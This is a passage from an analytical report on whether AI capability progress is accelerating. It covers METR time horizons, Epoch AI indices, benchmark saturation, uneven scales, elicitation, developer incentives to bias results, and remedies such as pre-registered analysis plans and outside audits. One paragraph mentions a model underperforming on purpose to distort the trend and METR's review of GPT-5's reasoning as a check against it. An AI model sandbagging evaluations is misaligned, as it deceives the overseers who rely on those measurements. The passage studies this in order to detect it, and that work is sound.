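Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: Epoch's general index, METR's task lengths and an index of maths benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several upward curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

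The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning problems in the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A trend test based on them could be triggered by an acceleration that doesn't extend to other work.

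### When the hard tasks run out

METR defines an AI's time horizon as how long a person takes to do software tasks that the AI completes half the time. Measuring it requires tasks long enough for the best models to fail. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it.

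METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, so if horizons double every four months, the interval covers over a year of progress. A comparison between that model and the next could therefore show a sharp acceleration or none at all.

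Saturated benchmarks usually hide an acceleration, as they did at first with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap between the two models became clear only on new benchmarks that were hard for the stronger one. But a new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when almost every model fails it, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty in such cases.

Harder tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

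METR expanded its tests again in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at coding but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what a senior researcher does, so leaving them out could make research look more automated than it is.

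Measurements can also arrive late. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's limited capacity may force it to delay results for a new model or skip some models. The public chart gained no new models from May until the November update, while people were arguing about whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

### Uneven and shifting scales

A ratio of slopes makes sense only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this for METR's time-horizon measure with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely changed among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to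 a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch like this can create a false trend break. A small gain in ability could carry a model from 2 minutes to 30, an increase of nearly four doublings that would ordinarily take more than a year. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's overall finding of exponential growth. When they estimated each AI's ability directly and rescaled the results, they almost matched METR's published trend. But they worry that longer tasks could contain new flat or steep stretches, which nobody would notice until several models had passed through them.

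*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more general objection that benchmark scores may only be able to rank models, in which case they can't show whether progress is accelerating. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI ability has equal units like that. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by defining progress as a rise on one named index. That rule would be usable, but someone would still have to show that a doubling on the index makes the world more dangerous.

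Some measurement errors matter less for a trend than for a single score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the growth rate is still right. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and distort the trend, and the analysis couldn't test for this.

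The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may also be growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations. That is a short period, and messy company tasks are hard to compare with benchmarks. But if the difference in growth lasts, a benchmark trend would exaggerate any speed-up in useful research.

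Better elicitation can also produce a trend break. In the illustration's three-model test, if progress hasn't changed but a better prompt raises only the newest model's score by 3 points, the slope ratio rises from 1 to 1.44. If the rate of progress has truly doubled but weak elicitation lowers the newest score by 3 points, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.56. A model that underperformed on purpose would also lower the ratio. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one defence, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely.

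When testing methods improve, testers can correct for the change by retesting older models with the new methods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) retested only 14 of the 33 models METR had previously measured, partly because some were no longer publicly available or needed major changes to the testing software. A developer has less reason to skip retesting, since it can keep its own old models.

### How a developer could tilt the result

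A high score helps a company sell a model, but a high slope ratio can bring in new safeguards and outside reviewers. Companies therefore have reasons to bias the test in either direction, and an outsider can't assume which one a developer's choices favor.

Choosing the breakpoint afterwards raises the error rates. In the illustration, a company that commits to using its latest three models and a cut-off of 1.5 misses 11% of doublings. If it can calculate the ratio with either the latest two or the latest three and report the lower result, it misses about 32%. A critic who reports the higher result has a false alarm rate of 32%.

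The choice of baseline can change the outcome when a result is close to the threshold. A new slope of 28 points a year is 2.06 times a baseline of 13.6, but only 1.87 times a baseline of 15. The choice of models can change the ratio by a similar amount. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Benchmark selection is harder to spot. A company could keep saturated benchmarks to hide an acceleration, or favour benchmarks in its strongest subjects to exaggerate one. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in their method, even though the questions are the same. They also looked for signs that developers had tuned models to the benchmarks they publicise. Models did better on those benchmarks by the equivalent of two to three months of progress, but a difference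 that size could easily have arisen by chance.

### Fixing the test in advance and checking it from outside

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole analysis plan before the next model is ready. The plan would specify the benchmarks and their weights, the testing methods, which models count, the breakpoint, the baseline and the cut-off. Epoch AI did a small part of this when it chose in advance to use six months as its main forecasting period. Because benchmarks saturate, the plan would also need a rule for replacing them, such as running the old and new sets on several of the same models.

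A published plan doesn't help if nobody can check the data. For its November assessment, METR saw internal data that included forecasts of a future model's results, so an outside evaluator with that access could check whether the model exceeded them. Because of the redactions, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew that the missing evidence mattered even though they couldn't examine it.

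Using several indicators can reduce both kinds of error. If three independent tests each miss 11% of doublings and raise false alarms 11% of the time, a rule that requires two of them to agree has error rates of about 4%. Tests that share data or subjects provide much less protection. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures all rely on programming and maths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be.

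In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose indicators that don't come from capability benchmarks, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it uses its compute, and what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than labour. These could help identify what caused faster progress. If progress doubled while headcount and compute grew at their usual rates and researchers handed most of their experiments to AI, automation would be a likely explanation. Some of these figures could also change before a new model is finished, giving an earlier warning than its benchmark scores.

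Other proposed metrics track whether people can still supervise the research. They include how often a company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, what its AI systems have permission to do, and how many errors human reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. They add that a rise in several at once can be more worrying than a rise in one, for example if a company uses AI more in important decisions while defects in the AI's work increase. They consider headcount, compute use and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, while retrospective studies of oversight would take much more effort. Companies could share commercially sensitive figures only with auditors or a few government officials, who could then check the cause of an acceleration without giving competitors the details.
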